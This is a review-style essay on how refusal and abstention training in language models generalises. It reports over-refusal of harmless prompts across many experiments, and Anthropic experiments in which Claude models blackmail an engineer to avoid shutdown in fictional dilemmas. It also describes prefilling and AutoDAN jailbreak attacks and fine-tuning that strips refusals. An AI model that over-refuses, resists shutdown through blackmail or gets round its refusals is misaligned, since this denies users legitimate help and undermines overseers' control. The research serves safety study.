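Inserting the marker doesn't change the model's parameters, so the unmodified model could already recognise many of these answers as harmful. It normally continued them because refusals in its training came only at the start of its turn, so it had learned to use position in the conversation as a proxy for when to refuse. The same happened in Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model from 2025. Its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 prefilled tokens, but above 95% even after 500 when the researchers reinserted the marker.

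### Making a decision before the reply

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the opening of a response largely determines the rest, and trains the model to make an explicit decision there. The model first writes an assessment of the user's intent, then the label "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. The researchers wanted to stop attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. They knew whether each training conversation was harmful, so a simple rule could reward the correct label on the final turn.

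The second column of the next table is an average over five sets of such attacks. XSB is another set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

| Model | Safe responses to attacks | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
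| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Training made both models much safer, but they then refused more than half of XSB's harmless prompts. On XSTest, again counting safe responses as refusals, d′ rose from about 1.5 to 2.1 in Llama and from 1.4 to 2.1 in Qwen. The models seem to have become both better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and more inclined to refuse. The harmless training conversations came from a general collection of chats, which probably included few harmless requests about alarming subjects.

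The model after this training diverged from the model before it throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterward. Removing the written decision made the model less safe on every set of attacks. Removing the assessment made it refuse more harmless requests, which suggests that the assessment helped the model make the right decision.

### Depth does not show what triggers a refusal

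Shallow alignment concerns how far into a response a refusal lasts, which is a separate question from what triggers the refusal. Researchers nonetheless often cite it as evidence that models have not learned what harm is.

A model could refuse every request to steal documents from a filing cabinet, however disguised, and help with every lawful request, yet have refusals so shallow that it completes a burglary guide if someone writes the first sentence. A second model could refuse any request containing the word "steal", even from a theft victim, and return to its refusal however much of an answer someone prefills. On a harmful request containing "steal", prefilling tests would favour the second model, even though its refusals depend on a word rather than on harm.

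Recovery training can teach a real model to refuse further into a harmful response without making it better at handling disguised requests. In Gemma-2-9B, it raised the refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens from almost zero to about half. Yet AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt, succeeded 92% of the time before this training and 94% after it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability.

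Researchers could learn more about what triggers a refusal by repeating the per-position measurement on matched harmless requests, along a helpful answer to each. If training had raised the probability of a refusal at the first word as much for these as for the harmful requests, the model would be reacting to something the two share. A large difference would suggest that the model reacts to harm, or at least to something that differs within each pair.

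Training can succeed by changing a response's opening phrase, and further training can quickly undo that change. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the model's output changed most in the first few tokens. When they strongly limited how much the first five tokens could change, the share was 4.6% after the full training run, compared with 88.9% without the limit. With a weak limit at every position, it was 86.2%.

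Even training on harmless data can change how a model begins its responses. Ten training steps on turning questions into database queries raised the share of harmful responses to 13.6%, and ten steps on summarising conversations raised it to 22.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to start helpful responses with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples began with the answer. Training it to drop those phrases may also have made it less likely to open with a refusal.

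## Experiments that vary how refusal is trained

Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders testing a released model usually don't know which prompts it was trained to refuse or what those prompts had in common. Researchers who train a model themselves have this information and can change one part of the training to see how refusals change.

### Training prompts with the harm removed

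Xue and colleagues built their test prompts from the training data. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each harmful training prompt, then rewrote the prompt to keep those events and remove the harm, as in the lawful filing-cabinet request. If GPT-4o refused the sanitised prompt, the researchers generated another. This check makes the prompts more likely to be harmless, but it may also have removed the most sensitive ones.

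GPT-4o then reworded each sanitised prompt at three levels. The lightest rewording kept every entity, event and action, the middle one could drop one of these, and the heaviest could drop any number. In the filing-cabinet example, the heaviest rewording is only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

Xue and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train an "uncensored" Llama 3, whose refusals another developer had removed. They trained Llama 2 on examples in which the refusal follows a short compliant opening. They trained each model either on harmful prompts alone or on a mixture weighted 0.2 harmful and 0.8 harmless. The table shows the share of harmless test prompts that each model refused.

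| Harmless test prompt | Llama 3: before / harmful only / mixed | Llama 2: before / harmful only / mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitised training prompt | 4% / 100% / 71% | 22% / 95% / 67% |
| Reworded, same content | 3% / 100% / 71% | 17% / 94% / 66% |
| Up to one element dropped | 3% / 100% / 64% | 15% / 92% / 62% |
| Any number dropped | 2% / 96% / 45% | 3% / 62% / 32% |

Both models refused about two thirds or more of the sanitised prompts, even with harmless data in the training mixture. Rewording the prompts while keeping their content barely changed how often the models refused, so they had not simply memorised the training sentences. They refused less often when the content was less like that of the training prompts, which suggests that they had learned to associate refusal with the events and objects in those prompts as well as with the harm.

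The heavier rewordings also made the prompts less sensitive. Before Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2, its refusals already fell from 22% to 3% across the rewordings. Subtracting these rates from the rates after training gives a rough correction. Mixed training raised Llama 2's refusals by 45 percentage points on the sanitised prompts and by 29 on the heaviest rewordings, so some of the decline remains. The uncensored Llama 3's few refusals before training don't show that the prompts were all equally sensitive, because an uncensored model would answer sensitive prompts too.

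The harmless training data may also have contributed to the decline. Vaguer requests are closer to the everyday instructions that this data taught the models to answer. When Llama 3 was trained on harmful prompts alone, it still refused 96% of the most heavily reworded requests.

Xue and colleagues compared activations in Llama 2 after training it on harmful prompts only. They took harmless general chat questions and measured how similar their last-token activations were to those of the sanitised training prompts, averaging from layer 15 onward. The refused questions were closer to the sanitised prompts than the answered ones were, whether the comparison used the 5 nearest sanitised prompts or the 20 nearest. Sensitivity could explain this result too, if the refused questions were also more sensitive.

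### Matched examples instead of generic ones

A stronger test is to train on the sanitised prompts. If refusal spreads because nothing in the training data separates harm from the context it usually appears in, then adding harmless prompts with the same context should stop the spread. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general collection, with 248 sanitised prompts, each paired with a helpful answer.

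The next table covers the uncensored versions of two models. The harmful and harmless requests come from JailbreakBench and share the same themes, so the difference between their results gives a harm gap. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model and training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap | GSM8K refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 20% | 10% | 10 | 0% |
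| Llama 3, fine-tuned with generic data | 100% | 96% | 4 | 96% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned with matched data | 97% | 56% | 41 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 22% | 6% | 16 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned with generic data | 100% | 90% | 10 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned with matched data | 99% | 75% | 24 | 0% |
| Llama 3, rewards with generic data | 100% | 67% | 33 | 0% |
| Llama 3, rewards with matched data | 95% | 18% | 77 | 0% |

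Fine-tuning on generic data made Llama 3 refuse nearly everything on these themes, harmful or not, and shrank its harm gap. Matched data widened the gap in every comparison, but it also led the models to answer more harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the share answered rose from 1% to 8% for the fine-tuned Llama 3 and from 8% to 25% for the reward-trained version.

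A looser threshold might therefore account for some of the wider gap. The discrimination measure d′ has no finite value when a model refuses 100% of harmful prompts, so a common correction counts half a failure to refuse instead of zero. With this correction, d′ rises from about 0.8 to 1.7 in the fine-tuned Llama 3, from 1.3 to 1.7 in Qwen and from 2.1 to 2.6 when training used rewards. All three increases suggest better discrimination, but the figures are imprecise because there were only 100 prompts of each kind.

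The refusals of mathematics problems are odd, because these problems don't resemble anything the model learned to refuse. Xue and colleagues suggest that matched data helps most in technical subjects because words such as "inject" and "drop" sound dangerous in some contexts but are routine in database work. That could explain why refusals of database questions fell from 99% to 5% in Llama 3, but school mathematics has few such words. Alternatively, the model may have learned to answer prompts written in Alpaca's style and refuse everything else. Matched data would prevent this, because the prompts to answer and the prompts to refuse have much the same style.

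Sanitised prompts reduced refusals more than generic data only when they closely matched the harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with reworded sanitised prompts as the harmless data and tested Llama 3 on Koala, a set of general user questions. It refused 21% of them after training on the original sanitised prompts, 55% when the rewording could drop one element and 60% when it could drop any number, compared with 57% after training on generic data. The improvement with the original prompts is unlikely to come from the model learning to answer whenever it sees a word like "legally", which may appear in many of the sanitised prompts, because Koala questions would not usually contain that word.

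This helps to explain why harmless look-alikes reduced over-refusal less for Lu and colleagues, who added only a few to their data, than for Chen and colleagues, who used a much larger share. Here every harmless example was a close contrast, and 248 of them reduced over-refusal more than 22,000 generic instructions did. But the fine-tuned Llama 3 still refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, up from 17% before any training. Xue and colleagues write that matched data reduced over-refusal below its original level, but with supervised fine-tuning it did not do so on any of the five harmless test sets.

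### Teaching a model to refuse harmless concepts

Models learn about harm during both pretraining and safety training, so it's hard to isolate the effect of one more round of training. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, avoided this problem by making models refuse concepts that no developer would want them to refuse, such as rivers. Their test set, SELECT, uses 394 concepts from YAGO, a database that organizes things by type. A model that has learned to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, but it should still answer questions about oceans (a sibling concept) and bodies of water in general (the parent concept).

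Vasisht and colleagues compared five ways of making a model abstain from questions about a concept, using questions written by GPT-4o. Two relied on prompting, with instructions given either alone or with worked examples and reasons. Activation steering checked whether a question's activations matched the concept and, if so, pushed the model towards refusing. The fine-tuned models learned from refusals paired with questions about the concept and its subtypes, along with five times as many examples from elsewhere with normal answers. Some of these models were then trained further with DPO.

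The averages below are for the four open models that received all five treatments.

| Method | Concept refused | Subtypes refused | Siblings and parents refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 78% | 54% | 21% |
| Instruction with examples | 92% | 72% | 33% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 14% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 31% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 63% | 46% | 15% |

Most methods made most models refuse more than 80% of questions about the concept itself. Across all methods and models, the refusal rate was 19 percentage points lower for questions about subtypes. With supervised fine-tuning, it was only 7 points lower, but the training data included questions about subtypes, so part of that advantage comes from direct training rather than generalisation. Supervised fine-tuning also caused more refusals of questions about neighbouring concepts than steering did.

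Fine-tuning and steering separated subtypes from neighbours about equally well, although their results look very different in the table. If we treat the averages as coming from one model, d′ is about 1.3 for fine-tuning and 1.4 for steering. Fine-tuning mainly lowered the threshold for refusing. Neither method taught the concept cleanly, even though "river" is a far clearer category than "harmful".

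Some errors come from gaps in knowledge, since a model can't apply a rule about rivers to an obscure river that it doesn't recognise as one. Vasisht and colleagues found that such gaps could explain at most 35% of the failures on subtypes. With instructions and steering, refusals also became rarer as subtypes got further from the concept in the hierarchy, falling by 20% to 60% between one step away and five steps away in Llama 3.1. In the fine-tuned versions, refusals held steady or rose with distance.

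Training a model to refuse a narrow concept caused more refusals of neighbouring concepts than training it to refuse a broad one. This fits the idea that refusal spreads by similarity, since two kinds of river have more in common than people and places do. But the results combine sibling concepts with parent concepts, and a question about a parent concept such as bodies of water may well concern rivers, so some of the refusals in the last column are defensible.

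Vasisht and colleagues also tested 156 combinations of concepts, such as bodies of water in England. The model should refuse only when both properties are present, so it should still answer questions about lakes in Africa or about England in general. The fine-tuned models refused about 90% of questions about subtypes of the combinations, but they also refused 52% of questions about siblings and parents. The models may have learned to refuse when only one of the two properties was present. A lower threshold for refusing could also explain the result, because d′ stayed close to its value for single concepts.

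Harm also often depends on a combination of details. Opening a filing cabinet becomes theft only without permission, and a model that learned to refuse requests because they mention a filing cabinet would make the error that Xue and colleagues observed. The comparison is limited because nothing before refusal training would lead a model to group the SELECT concepts by whether it should refuse them, whereas it may already group prompts by harm.

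### Removing refusal from one subject

Researchers can also test which prompts a model treats alike by removing refusal for one subject and checking whether the model still refuses on others. Refusal should weaken on every subject if a single judgement of harm controls it, but only on the chosen subject if each has its own cluster of prompts.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found an intermediate result. They removed refusal separately for cybersecurity and for a category they called safety, then measured refusals in seven subjects. The table gives Mistral-7B's refusal rates on five of those subjects.

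| Subject tested | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% |

Removing cybersecurity refusals affected safety refusals and little else. Removing safety refusals weakened refusals on most other subjects, though the model still refused nearly all toxic requests. Removing safety refusals also had the larger effect on Qwen2.5-7B, lowering its refusal rate from 93% to 13% on cybersecurity and from 100% to 62% on bias. Removing cybersecurity refusals lowered its refusal rate on safety only from 98% to 91%.

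Mushtaq and colleagues compared the subjects' activations at layer 5 of the original Mistral model. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations of safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with every other subject. Refusal loss broadly followed the same pattern. But this agreement is based on only two starting subjects. The safety prompts also came from general collections of harmful requests, so safety may have been the broadest category.

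Refusal loss also spread unevenly. Removing cybersecurity refusals reduced Mistral's safety refusals by 30 points, while removing safety refusals reduced its cybersecurity refusals by 57 points. Similarity between the two groups, measured by the overall size of the kernel, is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The amount of training and the variety of prompts could also matter.

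Training on refusals from the other subjects at the same time restored some of the refusals that the safety intervention had removed. Mistral then refused 69.5% of cybersecurity prompts, slightly more than originally, but only 56.5% of prompts about bias. Developers can therefore use added refusals to separate subjects that a model tends to treat together, much as they use matched examples to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, although the added refusals did not fully separate every subject here.

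### Different objectives, similar data

The experiments so far mostly change the prompts. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) kept the prompts largely fixed and changed what the models learned to do with them. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails.

Nguyen and colleagues trained one version of each model with plain supervised fine-tuning. For a second version, they put an explanation by GPT-4o of why the request was safe or harmful before each training response. They trained a third with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so they built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. They describe the comparison as matched, but any advantage for ORPO could come partly from its data.

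The table shows the share of harmful prompts that led to harmful responses on two test sets, then the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the models refused. StrongREJECT presents harmful requests plainly and in six disguises, while the WildJailbreak prompts are all adversarial. The last column is a rough d′ calculated from the WildJailbreak and XSTest results, with every safe response to a harmful prompt counted as a refusal.

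| Model and training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% | −0.2 |
| Llama, reasons | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% | 0.3 |
| Llama, preferences | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% | 1.2 |
| Gemma, plain | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 0.5 |
| Gemma, reasons | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemma, preferences | 0% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 2.3 |
| Qwen, plain | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% | 0.1 |
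| Qwen, reasons | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen, preferences | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% | 1.4 |

Plain fine-tuning produced both errors we would expect from a model that has learned what harmful prompts look like. Llama refused 60% of XSTest's questions, most of which are obviously harmless, and gave harmful responses to 48% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Llama may still have recognised some harm despite a d′ near zero, because WildJailbreak's disguises are much harder than XSTest's questions and the two sets contain no matched pairs. The scoring also differed, with a safety classifier checking WildJailbreak responses for harmful content and a list of phrases identifying refusals on XSTest.

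Adding reasons cut Gemma's harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 31% to 8% and its refusals of harmless questions from 36% to 1%. A threshold shift alone cannot lower both rates. The model became much better at telling these two sets apart, without any additional harmless look-alikes in its training data.

Including reasons in refusals could have this effect because fewer rules fit the data. A refusal of a request to steal documents, given without a reason, fits either a rule about stealing or one about documents. If the model must also write that the request is harmful because it seeks help with theft, a rule based on documents alone predicts the training text less well.

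The benefit was smaller in the other models and on harder prompts. Llama still refused 43% of harmless questions, and Qwen refused 24%. On WildJailbreak, reasons lowered harmful responses by 6 points in Gemma and less than 3 in Llama, and made no clear difference in Qwen. Most of the improvement on WildJailbreak was in over-refusal, so the problem of disguised harm remains largely unsolved.

A simpler explanation for the gains is that Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before responding to the test prompts, while the plain versions did not. They may have learned much the same thing about harm as the plain versions but had more chance to use it. Llama did not reason consistently, and its over-refusal fell by less than that of the other two. To separate the effects of training and test-time reasoning, researchers could train a model on the reasons and then make it answer without writing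 any.

Reasoning does not guarantee a good judgement either. In one case, Llama wrote that a disguised request for misinformation was safe and then complied. Training with reasons also seems to have reduced Gemma's general knowledge. The version trained with reasons answered 40% to 44% of 200 exam questions correctly, compared with 53% to 55% for the plain version. Llama's score fell by only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

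Preference training gave the fewest harmful responses in all three models, with far less over-refusal than plain fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen. The preference-trained Gemma model resisted nearly all the WildJailbreak attacks but refused 32% of harmless questions, compared with 1% for the version with reasons. Neither method was better on both measures, and their unequal data make them harder to rank. Small differences may also be unreliable. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same preference-trained Gemma model twice on 256 harmless prompts, 18 responses changed from refusal to compliance.

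The training objective also changed the models' activations. In all three models, the refusal directions after plain fine-tuning and preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasons. This shows that models trained on similar prompts can represent the decision whether to refuse differently, though a different direction isn't necessarily closer to the concept of harm.

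### Training with reasons at larger scale

In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains reasoning models to consider written safety rules before they answer. This could help with generalisation because a rule can apply to cases missing from the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on Anthropic's models, but put the explanations in the visible response instead of in separate reasoning.

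The experiment used fictional dilemmas in which the model acts on its own and could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model does well if it passes up the harmful action, but it has no request to refuse because nobody asks it for something harmful. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about refusal, though it addresses the same question of whether examples teach a principle or a set of situations.

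Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 conversations in which the model faced similar scenarios and always declined the unethical option, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new responses under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The model again acted acceptably in every example, but it more often explained its values and its reasons for acting. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

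Dataset size does not explain this difference, because a partial repeat with 8,000 conversations in each set gave similar results. Better explanations in the responses are the most likely cause, although the instructions could also have improved other qualities of the responses.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on a different kind of situation, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. After 3 million tokens of these, misbehaviour on the test was about 1%, the same as after 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. When the researchers left out the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehaviour rose to 19%.

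This transfer is evidence that training can teach something more general than a cluster of similar prompts, because a model that had learned only what the training situations looked like would have gained little from training on advice about somebody else's dilemma. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Its low scores on scenarios close to the training data were a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

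Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Adding descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary training on harmful requests also slightly improved the model's behavior in the dilemmas, although it never needed the tools. This second method is closer to refusal training, and its result suggests that varying the context of a harmful request can help even when the request stays the same.

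Anthropic has since proposed model spec midtraining to influence which rule a model learns when several fit the same demonstrations. Before the model learns from the demonstrations, it trains on documents that discuss the principles behind them. In the two-feature example, this would be like strengthening the harm feature before refusal training begins, which was also the purpose of Lu and colleagues' contrastive stage.

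These results don't show that developers can rely on broad generalisation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment covers the kind of character training that Kutasov and colleagues recommend, and he wrote it at the same company seven months later. The dilemma experiments show that good explanations can make training transfer further, but they tested a limited set of failures, mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

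### Blocking an unwanted feature during training

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a way to influence what a model learns without changing the training data, whereas matched examples and reasons both add information to it. Researchers find directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions, so the model has to fit the training data without using them.

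The two-feature example shows why this could work for refusal. The original training prompts were (1, 2) and (−1, −2), where the first number represents harm and the second alarming wording. If we set the second number to zero during training, the prompts become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and gradient descent gives the weights (1, 0). When we restore the alarm feature after training, its weight is still zero. The model then refuses both harmful prompts and answers both harmless ones, although the training data contained no prompt that had harm without alarming wording, or the reverse.

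Concept ablation has worked on a different kind of unwanted generalisation called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced these answers tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained for. This is evidence that researchers can steer which of several rules a model learns, but it does not show that they could stop refusal from spreading to harmless requests.

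For refusal, researchers would have to know which proxy to remove. Alarming vocabulary is an obvious candidate, but the experiments with sanitised prompts suggest that ordinary events and objects can also become associated with refusal, and researchers would not want to remove all of those. A direction for alarming wording might also contain information about harm, since the two usually occur together in text, so removing it could make the concept of harm harder to learn. A useful experiment would remove the direction during refusal training and test the model on harmful and harmless content, each in both alarming and plain wording.

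## Training models to admit what they do not know

Whether a model should say "I don't know" depends on both the question and what that particular model knows, which later training can change. Developers therefore can't label the training questions just by reading them. A request for help with a burglary, by contrast, is harmful whichever model receives it.

Some questions have no answer that any model could know. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, distinguish six situations in which a model should decline to give a definite answer:

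- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

Only the third depends on the model. One of their examples gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. A careful reader can see what is missing. A model could learn to recognise such gaps from the text alone, much as it could learn to recognise harm, without learning where its own knowledge ends.

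### Labels from the model's own mistakes

R-Tuning, a 2023 method, was an early attempt to train a model to abstain based on what it knows. Zhang and colleagues first asked the model the training questions and marked its wrong answers "unsure". They trained three models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on five question sets together and tested them on those sets and a sixth. They then ranked each model's answers by its confidence and calculated the average precision, which is highest when every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on both the five training sets and the new one, and they concluded that declining to answer is a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task.

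Average precision suits this question because it depends only on the order of the answers, so shifting the threshold cannot raise it. But it also rises when a model gets more answers right. When Zhang and colleagues trained on half the subjects in a single question set and tested on the other half, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in only four of six comparisons.

They also tested the models on questions that contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. R-Tuned models declined 87% to 99% of these, while the original models declined 2% to 28% even when allowed to refuse. Those test sets contained no answerable questions, so the whole increase could have come from the models becoming more willing to decline questions in general. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the reluctance to answer that models learned from R-Tuning generalised further than their judgement about when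 to answer.

The training labels correlate with other properties of the questions. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The "unsure" questions had higher perplexity than the "sure" ones in 13 of 15 combinations of model and question set. For LLaMA-7B on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, perplexity averaged 116 for "unsure" questions and 22 for "sure" ones. A different model, GPT-3.5, also gave more varied answers to the "unsure" questions in 13 of 15 cases. A model could therefore fit many of the labels by learning which questions look difficult. It would then decline difficult-looking questions that it can answer and make up answers to easy-looking ones that it can't.

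A correct answer is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning then marks the question "sure". Zhang and colleagues tested a variant that needs no answer key. They asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". The variant's average precision was higher than the original method's in 8 of 12 comparisons. Its labels reflect the model's knowledge more closely, although a question will still be marked "sure" if the model repeats the same mistake ten times.

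### How models treat unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offered an explanation of what such training teaches. During fine-tuning, a model can learn the right response to a familiar question by drawing on what it already knows. For an unfamiliar question it has nothing to draw on, but it can still reduce its loss by learning which responses usually accompany unfamiliar questions. The best single guess for all of them is

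P* = the distribution P that minimises Σ ℓ(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples and sᵢ is the desired response to example i, or the reward function in reward training. In supervised fine-tuning, P* is simply the mix of responses attached to those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on P* whenever it met an unfamiliar question.

Researchers trained three versions of Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. The first version learned the correct answer to every question. The second learned "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, and the third learned it for equally many questions chosen without regard to familiarity. On new questions, the first version made up more answers as the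 questions became less familiar, while the second said "I don't know" more often. The third said it about equally often at every level of familiarity.

The third version rules out the simplest threshold explanation because it was trained on as many examples of "I don't know" as the second. The choice of examples therefore taught the second version when to abstain. Models can learn to give other responses to unfamiliar questions in the same way. Kang and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions where the answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's answers drifted towards an even split between B and C.

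These experiments show that a model can base its response on something close to its own ignorance. They don't show how far this generalizes, because the new questions came from the same collection as the training questions. Within one collection, an obscure topic could still be a good proxy for the model not knowing the answer.

In reward training, the size of the rewards determines how unsure a model has to be before it should abstain. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

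2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

which is more than 0 only if p is above 0.6. When they changed the reward for abstaining to −3, answering was never worse than abstaining. The models behaved accordingly on unfamiliar questions, abstaining under the first scheme and guessing under the second. "Does not know" is therefore a matter of degree, and part of the target property is a cut-off that the developers choose.

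### Losing abstention while learning new facts

If models answer unfamiliar questions as they were trained to answer unfamiliar examples, then teaching a model new facts should make it more likely to answer confidently when it doesn't know, because each new fact is an unfamiliar example paired with a confident answer. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both of which had abstained appropriately beforehand, on two sets of fictional facts and one of news from 2025. When they then asked questions that the models could not have known the answers to, they found the predicted effect.

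Once both models had been fine-tuned in the ordinary way, on all parameters, human judges found no appropriate admission of ignorance in either model's answers on any of the three datasets. One question was whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025 (the correct answer was Pope Francis). The original Llama model replied that it had no information about this. After fine-tuning on data unrelated to the question, it answered that Farrell had announced the death of a 14-year-old boy.

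R-Tuning did not prevent the loss. With it, the models admitted ignorance on at most 19% of the questions. Mixing in other unseen data during fine-tuning did better, with rates of 49% to 81%.

Shen and colleagues' own method, SEAT, has two parts. It freezes most of the model's parameters, chosen at random, and it adds a second term to the loss:

L = L(new facts) + γ · KL(original model ‖ new model)

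The second term uses a copy of each training example in which the person or thing it is about is replaced with an invented one. The term measures how far the new model's response to this copy diverges from the original model's, and γ sets its weight. The example and its copy form a matched pair, and the model has to learn the answer for the name in the example while keeping its old response for the invented name. Models trained this way admitted ignorance on 95% to 100% of the unanswerable questions and still recalled the new facts almost perfectly.

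Shen and colleagues attribute the loss of abstention to the fine-tuned model's activations drifting away from the original ones. The results also fit Kang and colleagues' account. Ordinary fine-tuning data on new facts contains only confident answers, so a model can fit it by always answering. The altered examples restore the missing contrast, as sanitised prompts did in refusal training.

### Abstaining on questions with an answer

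A test of abstention needs questions that a model cannot answer and similar ones that it can. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, built one from the online encyclopedia of the video game Minecraft. They gave models access to its pages as they stood on March 31, 2025, and wrote 300 questions about features that appeared later. Another 700 questions had answers in those pages. For each question, a search program supplied five short passages.

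One unanswerable question is how much protection copper horse armour gives. The older pages describe leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour but not copper. A model passes if it responds that it lacks the information. It fails if it makes up a number, or if it denies that copper horse armour exists, because it has no basis for that denial.

Thakur and colleagues tested three small models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. The Trust-Align models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and Abstain-R1 learned from rewards. The table compares them with the models they started from and with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which was not specially trained to abstain. The last column counts abstaining as correct when the question is unanswerable and as a false alarm when it is answerable.

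| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 2% | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 4% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's instructions | 75.7% | 24.1% | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 2.6% | 2.6 |

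The two approximate figures are calculated from the models' accuracy on all answerable questions and on those they attempted. Trust-Align 3B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 36% to 89%, but the model attempted only 44% of the answerable questions, and its discrimination fell. A test with only unanswerable questions would have shown a large success. The results for Abstain-R1 are more favourable. Its special instructions alone produced most of the increase in abstention, but the training seems to have improved discrimination somewhat compared with the original model under the same instructions.

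Whether Trust-Align 3B declined a question had little to do with the question's difficulty. Other models scored 66% on the answerable questions it declined and 69% on all answerable questions. Its starting model, which is a better guide to what it could have known, scored 43% on the declined questions and 49% overall, which implies about 57% on the questions Trust-Align attempted. The declined questions were slightly harder for the starting model, but if training had taught Trust-Align to recognise what it did not know, the starting model should have scored close to zero on them.

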